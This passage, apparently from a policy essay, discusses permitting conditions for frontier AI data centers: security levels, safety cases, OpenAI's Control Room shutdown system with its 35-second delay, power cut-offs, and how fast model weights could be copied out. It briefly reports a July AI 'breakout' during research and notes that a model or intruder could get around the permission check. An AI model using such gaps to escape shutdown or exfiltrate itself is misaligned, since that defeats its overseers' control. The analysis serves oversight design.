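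SL5, the top security level, affects the building itself. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) designs an SL5 site from scratch, with computers split into separate compartments and network links that physically carry data in only one direction. Much of this is too expensive to add to a finished building. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort just to reach SL5, so a permit that required it on opening day would probably lead to a waiver. A more realistic condition would require SL3 or SL4 at opening and a building that can take SL5 equipment later.

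A safety-testing requirement has to specify when the tests take place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A permit that required tests only before public release would have missed the July breakout, which happened during research. Earlier tests would need a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). The company would like these documents to become safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments like those nuclear plant operators submit, but it admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous.

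The most detailed public example of emergency shutdown is OpenAI's Control Room, a central system that tracks the model jobs on the company's research computers. A monitoring program watches a model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software checks its permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds from the stop order because the software briefly stores permissions to save time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request. OpenAI's public services run on a separate setup with its own shutdown tools.

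Refusing by default is an improvement on the blowout preventer at Macondo, which could help only if it worked. But the 35 seconds, like the pipeline rule's 30 minutes, start only when someone or something decides to intervene. If a problem goes undetected for three hours, the model will have had three hours and 35 seconds to act.

Stopping a job is also quite different from cutting off a building's power.

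| | Stopping a job | Cutting the power |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | One job, while others continue | Every computer on the site |
| Speed | 35 seconds from a decision, at OpenAI | 30 minutes from an instruction, at Texas's shared sites |
| What could defeat it | An intruder or model that gets around the permission check | Batteries and backup generators |
| Cost of a false alarm | Small | Lost work and perhaps damaged hardware |

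Officials and managers hesitate when stopping is expensive, so operators will use the cheaper software method much more readily. The power switch is needed if the software no longer responds to commands. A permit condition that requires only that computing stop within ten minutes would let an operator install just one of the two.

### One site, three approvals

Suppose the Nevada company puts its 300-megawatt campus on leased federal land. It needs the lease, a grid connection from the utility, and a state air permit for its turbines and backup generators. The government wants SL4 security, a 30-day government test of every new model before it runs at the site, and a shutdown within ten minutes of an order.

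**The lease** can include all three. If the agency has a year to finish, the drug studies suggest that it will often sign in the last month or two, with details still vague. The lease might promise "appropriate" security, or a shutdown "at the request of a competent authority" that nobody identifies until an emergency. To avoid this, the agency could start its clock only when the security plan and wiring diagrams are complete, and review the site twice. The first review, before construction, would settle the switches, the network links and the layout of the server halls. The second, before the servers are turned on, would settle the staffing, the drills and which official can order a shutdown. Because Title IV makes later changes risky, the lease should also adopt future versions of the security standard.

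The testing condition has a problem that better drafting won't solve. The company that signs the lease may only own the building and rent the computers to an AI developer, in which case it may not know what is running there. Even if the developer signs too, it can run the new model on private land in another state during the 30 days, so the lease would delay the model's arrival in Nevada by a month without delaying its use. A testing duty therefore belongs with the developer, where Amodei and the state laws place it, and the lease can require every tenant to show that it has complied.

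**The grid connection** brings in a second authority, the utility, which wants to avoid losing a large customer all at once. If the operator stops every job in 35 seconds and idle chips draw a fifth as much power, the grid loses 240 megawatts of load almost as suddenly as if someone had opened a breaker. The utility may therefore require the site to reduce its load gradually, which would leave the operator with two permits it can't obey together. The agency and the utility should settle this before either signs. For example, the operator could stop the dangerous job at once, fill the gap with meaningless calculations, which some AI companies already run to smooth their power use, and reduce the load by 30 megawatts a minute over the ten minutes. For an emergency in which nobody trusts the software, the utility would have to plan for the sudden loss of the site, as it does for the failure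 of a large power plant.

The utility's meter can't show whether the models are running on the site's own generators, so the lease should require meters at the server halls.

**The air permit** can't lawfully include any of the three requirements, but equipment added under it can make the shutdown plan fail. State staff decide how many generators and turbines the site may have, and under a standard permit like those in Texas they may do so with little or no notice to anyone. If the federal agency approves a plan that disconnects 60 generators, and a year later the company adds 20 more under a minor permit, the shutdown no longer works even though both agencies followed their rules. MCAS was the same kind of failure. The remedy here is a lease condition that forbids the operator to start any new power source, including rented turbines on trailers, until the federal agency has added it to the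 shutdown plan and watched a test.

Once the campus opens, the most likely failure is that inspectors never return, as seems to have happened at most of the wetland projects that the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw. The lease could set inspection dates and make the developer pay for the inspections. The inspectors should not also process permits, since that work crowded out inspections at the Bureau of Land Management. The lease should also bind later owners, as the Texas order did. The agency could also let the developer run new server halls only if it passed its last inspection, because the developer will care much more about that permission than about a fine.

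### Where the comparison is weak

Most of the evidence on faster permitting concerns things that stay in one place, such as wells, power lines and wetlands, but a model can be copied and moved. If its weights fill two terabytes, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 27 minutes. Neither Control Room nor a power switch in Nevada can stop a copy that is running in another country. Permits could still help slow a theft, because an inspector can check the physical capacity of a site's outgoing links. At 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, though a site that serves many customers would need far more capacity than that.

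The know-how behind a model is harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods that make AI systems better, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these methods. Even perfect physical security at a data center would not protect methods that engineers could disclose elsewhere.

The harm can also happen far from the site. The people whom OpenAI's models hurt in July were not neighbors of a data center. Much of the permitting system depends on neighbors to attend hearings, notice generators and sue, but they have little reason to learn about a model's behavior and no way to observe it.

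Unlike accidents, theft by spies is also targeted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes sites that concentrate enormous value and face both hostile states and sophisticated insiders. If a company keeps the same weights at ten sites and nine are secure, a competent spy will go to the tenth. Error rates averaged over hundreds of files are a reasonable guide to the total damage from badly reviewed wells, but the risk of stolen weights depends mostly on the least secure site, so a 95 percent compliance rate could be a poor guide to that risk.

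AI companies change their operations much faster than agencies issue permits. Within weeks of the July breakout, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and announced new rules for the rest. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Both interventions applied directly to models rather than to buildings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to the slow-speaking tree creatures in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is a fair description of at least the pipeline agency.

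Few agencies have people who could judge a security plan at SL4 or a safety case for a training run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposals for federal oversight for reading as a list of obligations when they depend on steps that have to come first. A test that only the developer understands would leave the government in the position the FAA was in with MCAS. The Institute for Progress proposes borrowing staff from the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and other agencies that already defend secrets, which would help more with preventing theft than with testing.

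Other differences make data centers easier to regulate than most of what agencies have permitted. There are few of them. Quarterly inspections of 40 frontier compute facilities would take 160 visits a year, about as many as the chemical security program used to make in a month. Their sponsors can afford to pay for the inspectors, and will need more approvals if they want to expand. An inspector could tell from power readings whether the computers were running, and whether they had stopped during a drill, but not which model was on them.
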